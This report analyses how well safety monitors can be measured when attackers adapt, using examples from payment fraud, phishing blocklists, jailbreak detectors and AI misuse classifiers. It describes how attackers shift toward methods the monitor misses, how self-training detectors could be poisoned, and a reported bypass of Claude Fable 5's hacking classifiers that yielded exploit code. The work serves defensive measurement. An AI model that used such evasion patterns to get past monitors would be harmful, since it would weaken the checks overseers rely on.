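# Measuring the effectiveness of safety monitors when attackers adapt faster than evidence accumulates

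## What is being estimated, and why do responsive attackers make it hard?

A safety monitor is an automated system that flags or blocks harmful use of a service. Banks and online shops use monitors to catch payment fraud, email providers use them to catch spam, and AI companies use them to catch people seeking a model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The obvious measure of a monitor is the share of attacks it catches. Estimating that share is straightforward when attacks are plentiful and attackers don't respond to the monitor. But in fraud and AI misuse, attacks are a tiny part of traffic, and blocked attackers try something else, sometimes before there is enough data to estimate how well the monitor caught their old method.

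Misuse classifiers look for harmful purposes in users' requests to an AI model and in the model's actions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Reflection AI to detect hacking. Its input is the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set would trigger it. At that threshold, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, while a second language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers also replayed attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had adapted to the underlying model, and estimated that the classifier would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers got no feedback from the classifier,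 so they could not adjust to it.

A jailbreak filter guards against prompts that trick a model into answering questions it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Anthropic developed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter processed real traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Separately, red-teamers (people recruited to break the system) made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

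*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes Amazon's fraud detector, which combines the risk scores of several separate modules and then either passes an order or sends it to a human investigator. To decide, it compares the price of the goods with the cost of investigating and of annoying an honest customer.

### Rates and base rates

Four quantities describe any of these systems.

| Quantity | Definition |
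|---|---|
| Detection rate | attacks flagged ÷ all attacks |
| Miss rate | attacks not flagged ÷ all attacks |
| False positive rate | legitimate requests flagged ÷ all legitimate requests |
| Base rate | attacks ÷ all requests |

The detection rate and the miss rate add up to one. Names vary between fields. For example, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI monitors, uses the term "miss rate" in the same way but calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

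The base rate of fraud is public for card payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, which is 0.015%, or one in about 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for the rest. Someone who drew card payments at random and checked each one would need about two million draws to find 300 frauds, but only about 300 draws to find 300 legitimate payments.

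A low base rate also reduces the share of alerts that are genuine, known as precision. If π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, precision is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F). Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report precision for detectors that look for AI agents taken over by planted instructions. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate session 88% of the time, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal cases, so those tests give little idea of the mix of true and false alerts an analyst would face.

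When legitimate requests far outnumber confirmed attacks, a monitor's false positive rate can be estimated precisely much sooner than its detection rate, because the precision of each estimate depends on how many cases of the relevant kind have come in. A confirmed attack is an attempt that a reviewer, a victim's report or another reliable source has established to be an attack. Suppose a monitor handles 100,000 requests a week, including 10 confirmed attacks. If it wrongly flags 50 legitimate requests in the first week, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate already runs from roughly 0.04% to 0.07%. If it catches nine of the ten attacks, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 55% to 99.7%, so the monitor could be poor or excellent. Ten such weeks, with 90 of 100 attacks caught, would narrow that interval to between 82% and 95%.

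Finding misses also takes more work than finding false positives. Reviewers can count false positives by reading the few dozen requests the monitor flagged, but the misses are somewhere among the other 99,900 or so.

Anthropic's figures for its jailbreak filter are also stronger on false positives than on misses. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues actually measured the share of all queries that the filter flagged, but the difference hardly matters, because false positives cannot outnumber flags. A month of live traffic therefore gives a good estimate of the false positive rate. The evidence on misses comes from a separate exercise with hired attackers and rests on a single event.

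### A detection rate belongs to a mix of attacks

A monitor's detection rate depends on the mix of attacks it faces. If attackers use several methods, and the monitor catches a share d₁ of the first, d₂ of the second and so on, its overall detection rate is the weighted average w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, where each weight w is that method's share of current attacks. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of attacks by one method and 40% by another. While the first method makes up 95% of attempts, the detection rate is about 95%. If attackers switch to using the two methods equally, it falls to 69%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. An estimate that was accurate last month could therefore be far too high next week.

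Real mixes produce gaps at least this wide. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports on Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta that looks acceptable on a benchmark of harmful requests. The model behind a filter refuses many of these requests itself, so the filter only matters for the ones the model would answer, and Llama Guard 3 let through nineteen in twenty of those. Both the model and the filter treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to catch the same requests, which gives attackers a strong reason to send less bluntly worded ones.

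The mix of attacks in payment fraud has changed over time. European law requires banks to apply strong customer authentication, an identity check with at least two independent elements, to many electronic payments. This is a control rather than a monitor, but the same arithmetic applies. The EBA (2025) reports that it remains effective against the kinds of fraud that were dominant when the rules came into force, but criminals have turned to persuading account holders to send the money themselves, which an identity check does little to stop. The EBA and ECB found that this kind of fraud grew from 55% to 71% of fraudulent credit transfers between 2023 and 2024.

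Such changes are a form of concept drift, which is change over time in the data a classifier receives or in the relation between the data and the right answer. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, define it as a change in the joint distribution p(X, Y), where X is a transaction's features and Y is its status, fraudulent or legitimate. This distribution factors into p(Y), the base rate, and p(X | Y), which describes what fraudulent and legitimate transactions look like. A fixed monitor's detection rate depends only on what the attacks look like, so it can change substantially when attackers switch methods but not when they simply launch more attacks of the same kind.

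Some drift, called natural drift, happens whether or not a monitor exists. People pick up new slang, shops launch products and run promotions, and a pandemic changes what people buy. The monitor causes the rest. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who all worked at the travel site Booking.com, write that a fraudster blocked by a detection system will probably modify the attack until it succeeds. They add that fraud detection systems often face almost constant drift because of this behaviour. Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters "poke" around Amazon's system looking for holes, and that fraudulent orders then tend to gather just below the threshold for investigation.

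Provoked drift does more damage to an estimate than other drift because it pushes in one direction. A new product line may make fraud easier or harder to spot, whereas an adaptive attacker, one who chooses the next attempt based on how the monitor treated earlier ones, moves towards whatever the monitor misses. Attackers can do this without inventing new methods. Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters gradually do more of what goes undetected and less of what gets caught. In the weighted average above, that alone shifts weight from the 98% method to the 40% one.

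Attackers' adaptation can also be hard to detect. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) injected artificial drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect it without knowing which transactions were fraudulent. His indicators detected the drift every time the distribution of transaction features changed, but missed it when only the relation between those features and fraud changed. A fraudster who imitates ordinary customers is trying to produce the kind of change the indicators missed.

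Developers can cause drift even when no attacker reacts. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that improves the fraud check on its login page. The improved check stops some of the fraudsters who used to reach the payment page. This changes the population of fraudsters that the payment-page monitor has to detect, so its old detection rate no longer applies.

### Thirty weeks for one per cent

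If the monitor that meets 10 confirmed attacks a week has caught every one so far, we can calculate an upper bound on its true miss rate, m. If the attacks are independent, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher miss rate would make the unbroken run even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), in a medical setting where n independent patients have come through a trial without a certain side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n once n is larger than 30 or so.

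Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three. It has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule is needed because observing no events does not show that the event cannot happen, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns, and this applies equally to monitors.

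| Weeks | Confirmed attacks, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 4 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attacks, or 30 weeks, if the monitor catches every one. A single miss raises the requirement to about 475 attacks, or 47 weeks. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take nearly six years, even with no misses.

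Evidence time is how long it takes to collect enough confirmed attacks for an estimate of the required precision. It depends on how often attacks arrive and how tight a bound the developer wants. For this monitor and a 1% bound, it is thirty weeks, plus any wait for confirmation. Solozobov calls the gap between a decision and its confirmed outcome the "blind period", which can last weeks or months in card fraud. Adaptation time is how long attackers take to change their method after the monitor blocks them or is changed.

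Measurement becomes difficult when attackers adapt in less time than the developer needs to collect enough attacks. If attackers switch methods every four weeks, the developer never sees more than 40 attacks by the current method. The lowest upper bound it can then put on the miss rate for that method is about 7%, and it reaches that bound just as attackers abandon the method. Waiting longer yields more attacks in total, but no more by that method. A spam filter that met 10,000 confirmed attacks a week could face the same attackers without this problem, because it would collect the 300 it needs in about five hours. A developer that only needed to show a miss rate below 10% would also have enough time, since that takes three weeks.

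### What the 3/n rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and come from a fixed mix, and that every label is correct. Attackers break all of these assumptions, mostly without trying to.

The attacks are not independent because they come in campaigns. Tax and colleagues note that many fraud cases are near-copies from the same attack, sometimes sent from the same internet address, and a monitor that catches one copy will probably catch the others. Suppose the 300 attacks in the table came from six campaigns, and the monitor would either catch every attempt in a campaign or miss them all. The developer would then have six independent observations, and the upper bound would be 39% instead of 1%.

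The mix of attack methods doesn't stay fixed, because attackers adapt. Statistical tests can bound the rate of an event under what *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calls "specified observation laws", meaning an assumed rule for how the cases arise. Attackers don't have to follow that rule. Three hundred catches in a row bound the miss rate for the mix of methods attackers used over those 30 weeks, and the attackers who did badly during that time are the most likely to have switched methods since.

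Labelling errors occur in both directions. A blocked transaction never runs its course, so the fraud is only suspected, and Tax and colleagues argue that it should not count as a labelled case. Investigators also miss well-hidden fraud, which distorts the bound more because an attack that deceives both the monitor and the reviewers is never counted. Suppose the running example has one such attack a week in addition to the 10 confirmed ones. The true miss rate is then one in eleven, about 9%, but after 30 weeks the records show 300 attacks and no misses, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1%.

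## How fast do attackers adapt, and how fast do labels arrive?

The 30 weeks in the running example cover only the time it takes for 300 attacks to happen. Someone also has to confirm each one. In payment fraud, the confirmation often comes from a customer who notices an unfamiliar charge and disputes it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days. Consumer loan decisions take 12 to 36 months to check, and suspected money laundering sometimes takes years.

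### Waiting for fraud reports

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, measured the delay at Ant International, a payments company. For fraudulent transactions from April and May 2026, they counted the days until a bank reported the fraud or reversed the payment. About 65.5% of the reports arrived within 30 days, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 99% within 135. The count excludes reports after 26 October, so the slowest reports may take a little longer than these figures show. Because most reports arrive in the first month, Solozobov's range fits the time a company needs for a nearly complete record better than it fits a typical case.

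Suppose reports of the running example's ten weekly attacks arrive on Ant's schedule, spread evenly over the first 30 days. The average delay is then about a month, so the 300th confirmation comes at around week 35 instead of week 30. This delay hardly matters to a developer who can wait that long, but it matters much more if attackers switch methods every four weeks, because the developer will have confirmed only about 12 of the 40 attacks that used the current method before the next switch. If the monitor caught all 12, the upper bound on its miss rate is 22%, compared with 7% if all 40 had been confirmed and caught.

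Delay also biases the estimate, because catches and misses are labeled at different speeds. Tax and colleagues report that a fraud investigation takes minutes to days, while a notice from outside the company takes days to weeks. Investigators mostly look at transactions the monitor flagged, so confirmed catches come in first. Suppose the monitor catches eight of the ten attacks each week, investigators confirm those eight almost at once, and the two misses are reported on Ant's schedule. After four weeks, the records show 32 catches and two or three misses, a detection rate of about 93%, when the true rate is 80%. The estimate approaches the true rate as the late reports arrive, but by then the attackers may be using another method.

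Late labels can also make a monitor's flags look less accurate than they are. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector for coordinated fraud on an online platform, tested during an outbreak. A check of 20 flagged accounts found that the platform had deactivated all of them, many under fraud cases it opened later. Anyone who calculated precision on the day of the flags, using the fraudsters known then, would have counted the accounts in those later cases as false positives.

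Companies would like to detect trouble without waiting for labels. Solozobov tested four indicators that need no labels on 1.37 million loans. When he changed only the relation between the applicants' features and the outcomes, none of the indicators moved, which matches his earlier result on card transactions. The indicators use only the features and the model's scores, which he had left unchanged, so tuning them could not have helped.

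There is much less data on how fast fraudsters adapt. Tax and colleagues say the field has limited insight into how fraudsters respond, but they report that a rule investigators write to block a new kind of attack can stop working shortly afterwards. They also report that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. An estimate of how well a monitor catches an abandoned method may therefore become relevant again, and a developer who retrains a monitor only on recent fraud should check that it still catches the older kind.

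### Phishing sites that last a few hours

Researchers have timed attackers more closely in spam and phishing, although many of the measurements are now old. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) describes spammers changing how they wrote messages as each new kind of filter spread, but it gives no times. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) gives a rough interval of five or six weeks, after which some of the suspicious emails in its sample came back in slightly different form. The researchers thought this might be an attempt to get past updated spam filters.

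*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed timeline. Phishing pages often load logos and other files from the servers of the company they imitate, so the company can see when someone visits. The study used these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, to measure traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses that imitated one large financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first victim, when the attack had already drawn 62.73% of its victims. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. When a fraudulent transaction followed, it came an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit. A bank that relied on these transactions to discover phishing sites would therefore usually have found a site days after it had stopped attracting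 victims.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, point out that this sample covers a single brand, and only pages that load files from it, which most phishing sites don't do. They followed 286,237 reported phishing addresses of all kinds for five months, checking them every 30 minutes. Half went offline within 5.46 hours of the report, though a long-lived minority raised the mean to 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, listed 18.4% of the addresses after an average of 4.5 days, by which time 83.93% of the sites had gone offline.

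Estimates of blocklist delay vary widely, partly because researchers measure from different starting points. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median of 16.3 days for domains that attackers registered themselves, but it counts from the day of registration, when a site may not yet be in use. Delay and coverage also depend on where a site is hosted. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Google's list covered 74.2% of phishing sites on attackers' own hosting, with a median response time of 51 minutes. For sites on free hosting services, it covered 18.4%, with a median of six hours. A phisher could therefore gain several hours, and a much better chance of never being listed, by moving the same page to a free host.

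Expert confirmation is slower still. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an automated system that identified phishing campaigns a median of about eight days before JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response team, verified the addresses. The researchers present this as a head start for defenders, but it also means that anyone who accepts only expert-verified labels waits about a week longer. Many phishing sites won't last that long. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to their registrars. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains the researchers had not reported.

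However, attackers can abandon a site and keep using the same method. The largest campaign that Oest and colleagues observed lasted 259 days and used 41 known addresses. Lee and colleagues describe a campaign against Instagram users that changed its destination address nine times in 24 hours. Campaigns also continue after researchers find them. In *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of malware that steals passwords and other data, campaigns that used software as bait gained 43.5% of their infections after discovery, and those that used games gained 29.89%.

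Adaptation time therefore depends on what the monitor checks. A list of addresses goes out of date within hours, while a monitor that detects the bait or the page design may remain useful for weeks. Attackers can also change the page. Lee and colleagues found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, while those that barely changed lasted about two hours. They conclude that the changes help sites survive, but it could also be that sites that survive longer have more time to change.

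### Jailbreaks over ten months of 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of drift in jailbreaks. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a guarded model to answer most harmful questions.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic drawn from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's votes day by day, then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick whatever has the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining votes fastest. About 900 more jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection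 of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable to use, so the researchers relabelled the prompts, largely by hand, and kept about a third. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a record of real chatbot conversations, in which the researchers found 54 more jailbreaks.

When a detector was trained on the first month of data and not updated, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

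The researchers also tried self-training, which meant retraining the detector every week without any more human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the next detector's training data as if they were correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, self-training cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with the true label of every prompt did no better. Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for one week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's attacks.

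Self-training worked less well when the detector started with less data or faced bigger changes. After only one week of human-labelled data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector retrained on true labels. With monthly instead of weekly retraining, it missed 4.4%, about the same as with no retraining. The researchers also tested two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that drew harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one family and 14% of the other. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. It had a higher false positive rate, and the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

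Nine months is a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The drift they measured comes from people moving on to newer or more popular jailbreaks, for instance after developers have trained their models to resist the old ones. The simulation also adds new methods late, because a jailbreak from the website enters the data only on the day it received the most net votes, after the period when only a few people were using it. The 3,000 draws come from just 76 different jailbreaks, so most of them are repeats with a new harmful question attached.

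Self-training could backfire against attackers who adapt. If an attacker finds a prompt that the detector wrongly scores as harmless, the detector then trains on it as a harmless example, which could make the next attack easier.

Self-training also gives a developer no measure of how well it is working. The researchers know that their detector missed 0.3% of attacks because they had the true labels for the whole dataset. A company using self-training to save on labelling would not know its miss rate. If it paid people to label everything, it could keep up with drift this slow, because the dataset contains about 90 jailbreaks a week and collecting 300 would take a little over three weeks.

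### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

People can find a way past a new safeguard much faster than that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to block potentially harmful hacking requests, and deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. By 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past these safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one.

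That day the government put export controls on both models, so Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them. Since it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier to block the technique in the report. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

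The government evidently considered the bypass serious enough to justify export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the technique as bypassing the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and involved only routine defensive work. It reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but Poireault's magazine had reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban.

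The disagreement matters for measurement because it concerns what counts as an attack. The classifier missed an attack if the Amazon researchers' requests were the kind it was supposed to stop, but if they were asking for harmless help, its detection rate is unaffected. Collecting more cases wouldn't settle this. Anthropic, which says the industry has no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is, has proposed a scale based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

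Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. It doesn't say how many attempts it tested. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 300 attempts without a miss, which a developer can produce quickly once it knows the technique. Even then, the result would be little evidence of how well the classifier blocks the next technique. Live attacks would have provided almost no evidence in the time available. At ten confirmed attacks a week, a monitor would have encountered about four between the launch and the suspension, and catching all four would only have ruled out miss rates above 53%.

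Researchers found this bypass, so the episode shows how quickly skilled people can get around a new safeguard, rather than how quickly criminals do.

### Adaptation time and evidence time compared

A large supply of cases can make up for fast-moving attackers, as it does for the spam filter that receives 10,000 attacks a week. Lee and colleagues had enough cases to measure the blocklist's coverage precisely, even though most of the sites disappeared within hours. The third column of the table mostly shows how long it takes to detect or confirm a single attack, so evidence time is longer than the column shows wherever attacks are scarce.

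| Setting | Adaptation time | Time for evidence to arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud, 2026 | Not measured | 30 days for 65.5% of reports, 135 days for 99% | Han and colleagues |
| Phishing sites imitating one brand, 2018–19 | 21 hours from first victim to last | 9 hours to detection, 16 to full browser warnings | Oest and colleagues |
| Phishing sites imitating many brands | Median of 5.46 hours online after a report | 4.5 days to Google's blocklist, for the 18.4% it lists | Lee and colleagues |
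| Public jailbreaks, 2023 | Months, if attackers ignore the detector | About 3 weeks to collect 300, if people label every prompt | Piet and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days or less to a reported bypass | 18 more days to a published figure, for one technique | Anthropic |

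## How precise can an estimate be when the target keeps moving?

A developer who wants to know a monitor's current detection rate has to decide how much old data to use. In the running example, this week's ten confirmed attacks are up to date but too few for a precise estimate. The last 30 weeks provide 300 attacks, but many of them happened when attackers used a different mix of methods.

Suppose the detection rate falls steadily from 98% to 80% over ten weeks. A developer who averages all ten weeks gets about 89%. The usual 95% confidence interval for 89 catches in 100 attacks runs from 81% to 94%, which excludes the current rate of 80%. Averaging only the last four weeks gives about 83%, which is closer, but the interval widens to between 67% and 93%.

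### Choosing how far back to look

Let p be the detection rate, L the number of confirmed attacks a week, and D the most that the detection rate can move in a week. The developer averages the results of the last w weeks. Chance makes this average uncertain, with a variance of about p(1 − p)/(Lw). The average is also out of date. The attacks in the window are w/2 weeks old on average, so their detection rate can differ from today's by up to Dw/2. Adding the variance to the square of this bias gives a limit on the expected squared error:

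squared error ≤ p(1 − p)/(Lw) + (Dw/2)²

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w = (2p(1 − p)/(LD²))^(1/3)

Putting this window back into the formula and taking the square root gives an error of about 0.87 × (2p(1 − p)D/L)^(1/3). The table shows the results for a detection rate of 90% and ten confirmed attacks a week.

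| Most the rate can move in a week (D) | Best window | Attacks in the window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 16.5 weeks | 165 | 2.9 points |
| 2 points | 3.6 weeks | 36 | 6.2 points |
| 5 points | 1.9 weeks | 19 | 8.4 points |
| 20 points | 0.8 weeks | 8 | 13.3 points |

For the monitor that catches 98% of attacks by one method and 40% by another, the detection rate falls two points in a week if about 3% of attacks move from the first method to the second, and 20 points if about a third do.

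A developer can make up for scarce attacks by waiting if the detection rate is constant, but under steady drift, waiting stops helping once the records cover the best window. If the rate can move two points a week, a developer with ten attacks a week can't count on an error below about six points, however long the monitor runs. Only more confirmed attacks per week or slower drift would lower that limit.

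Halving the error takes four times as many attacks when the rate being estimated is constant. Under drift it takes eight times as many a week, because the developer has to collect four times as many attacks in half the time. With 80 attacks a week instead of ten, the best window shrinks from 3.6 weeks to 1.8 and the error falls from 6.2 points to 3.1. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,300 confirmed attacks a week.

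L counts only independent attacks, so campaigns of near-identical attacks reduce it. If the ten weekly attacks come from two campaigns, L could be as low as 2, and at two points of drift a week the error would rise from 6.2 points to about 10.5.

Delays in labeling add error that more labels can't remove. If confirmation takes four weeks, the newest attacks in the records are four weeks old, and the detection rate may have moved eight points in that time. The best window shortens to about two weeks, and the error roughly doubles, to 12 points. Even with an unlimited supply of attacks, the possible error would still be eight points.

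If the developer knows which method each attack used and exactly how well the monitor catches each of the two methods, it only has to estimate how many attackers use each one. At two points of drift a week, this reduces the error from 6.2 points to 4.7. The remaining error is there because the mix of methods keeps changing.

The public jailbreaks of 2023, whose users were not trying to get past the detector, are an easier case. Piet and colleagues' results imply about 0.14 points of drift a week and about 90 jailbreaks a week. If the drift was steady, the best window would be about eight weeks and the error about one point.

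### When attackers switch all at once

The window formula assumes that this week's detection rate can differ only so much from last week's, which fails when attackers abandon one method for another. Even if a monitor caught 98% of attacks by the old method over hundreds of cases, those cases may provide no evidence about the new one. Until the first attack by the new method is confirmed, the detection rate for that method could be anything from 0% to 100%.

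Setting D to a large value doesn't solve the problem. If the rate drops from 98% to 40%, D would have to be 58 points, and the formula would give a window of about four attacks. The window would stay that small, because a D of 58 points means the rate could jump that far every week. After a single switch, though, the rate is steady again, so the developer should use all the data since the switch and none from before it.

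*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) analyses this case as a "change point" and shows that a well-chosen window can give an estimate about as accurate as an ordinary one from the data collected since the change. In the running example, if the monitor catches 40% of attacks by the new method, the error is about 15 percentage points after one week and 8 after four.

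Large drops in a monitor's detection rate are easy to notice. If the rate falls from 98% to 40%, the monitor will miss about six of the next ten attacks. A fall to 85% is much harder to see, because more than half the time the monitor will miss at most one of the next ten. Even if the rate stays at 98%, the monitor will miss at least one of ten attacks about one time in five.

### The cube-root limit

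Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have studied whether a cleverer method can do better than averaging, mostly for a learner that has to predict answers while the rule behind them changes. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) considers a learner that sees one example at a time, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. From one example to the next, the correct rule may change its answer on at most a share Δ of all possible examples.

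The difficulty also depends on how varied the possible rules are. Helmbold and Long measure this by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. Their algorithm picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent examples. It keeps the chance of a mistake below ε as long as Δ is at most about ε²/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. For two common kinds of rule, they also prove that no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has. The best achievable error therefore grows roughly as the square root of dΔ.

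When drift is small, a square root gives a smaller error than the cube root in the window formula. Helmbold and Long can achieve a square root because, in their setting, some rule always fits the current labels exactly, so mistakes soon expose a bad rule. A single miss can't rule out a high detection rate in the same way, because a monitor that catches 90% of attacks still misses some. Summarising later results in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that when no rule fits perfectly, the lowest achievable error above that of the best rule grows as the cube root of dΔ.

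Ma and colleagues study labels that are wrong at random, as might happen if reviewers made occasional mistakes. In principle, a learner can still achieve the square root of the drift. But for linear classifiers, they give strong theoretical evidence that any algorithm fast enough to be practical is limited to the cube root. This affects developers who retrain a monitor on drifting data more than those who only measure one.

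A theorem in Mazzetto and Upfal's *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) applies directly to a detection rate. It concerns independent samples that each have one of k possible outcomes. Between one sample and the next, the probabilities may change by at most Δ in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If there are enough samples, on the order of (k/Δ²)^(1/3), then the smallest expected error that any estimator can guarantee is

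Θ((kΔ)^(1/3))

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". A confirmed attack has two outcomes, caught or missed, so k is 2. If the rate moves by at most D a week and L attacks arrive each week, Δ is D/L. The error therefore grows as (D/L)^(1/3), as in the window formula, and a simple average over the right window achieves it. Other methods may improve the constant, but none can beat the cube root in the worst case.

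The running example shows why. Suppose the detection rate was 90% until 3.6 weeks ago and has since risen or fallen by two points a week, so it is now either 97% or 83%. The average rate over those weeks differs by only about seven points between the two cases. Chance typically moves the average of 36 attacks by about five points, so the records often can't show whether the monitor has been getting better or worse. This problem can persist, since Mazzetto and Upfal prove that some patterns of drift keep the average error at the cube-root level indefinitely.

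Drift does less harm when it reverses. If a detection rate rises by two points one week and falls by two the next, D is the same as for a rate that falls by two points every week, but data from 30 weeks ago are still accurate to within two points. The developer could average all 300 attacks and expect an error of about two points instead of six. Drift might reverse like this when attacks follow weekly or seasonal patterns, or when fraudsters keep returning to old methods, but not when attackers move steadily towards whatever the monitor misses.

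### Working without knowing the drift

The formula needs a value for D, which developers rarely know. Several methods choose the window from the data instead.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a method that starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling its window of recent samples. At each step, it compares the results from the shorter and longer windows. If chance could explain the difference, it continues. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the shorter window. The algorithm never estimates the speed of drift, yet its error is within a constant factor of what a developer could guarantee by choosing the best window with full knowledge of the drift.

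Han, Huang and Wang estimate the current error of one fixed model from batches of data collected over time, a problem even closer to the monitor's. For each possible window, they compute the average error and its uncertainty. If the average differs from those of shorter windows by more than the uncertainties can explain, they treat the excess as a sign of drift. They then pick the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and uncertainty. The method's estimation error is close to the best possible for both gradual drift and sudden switches.

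These guarantees are of little use when attacks are scarce. For the running example at 95% confidence, Han, Huang and Wang's formula gives an uncertainty of more than 100 percentage points for one week's ten attacks, and about 38 points for four weeks' worth. Neither figure includes their correction for trying many windows. The method would work well for a spam filter with 10,000 confirmed attacks a week, but it would often fail to warn a developer with ten that a window was too long.

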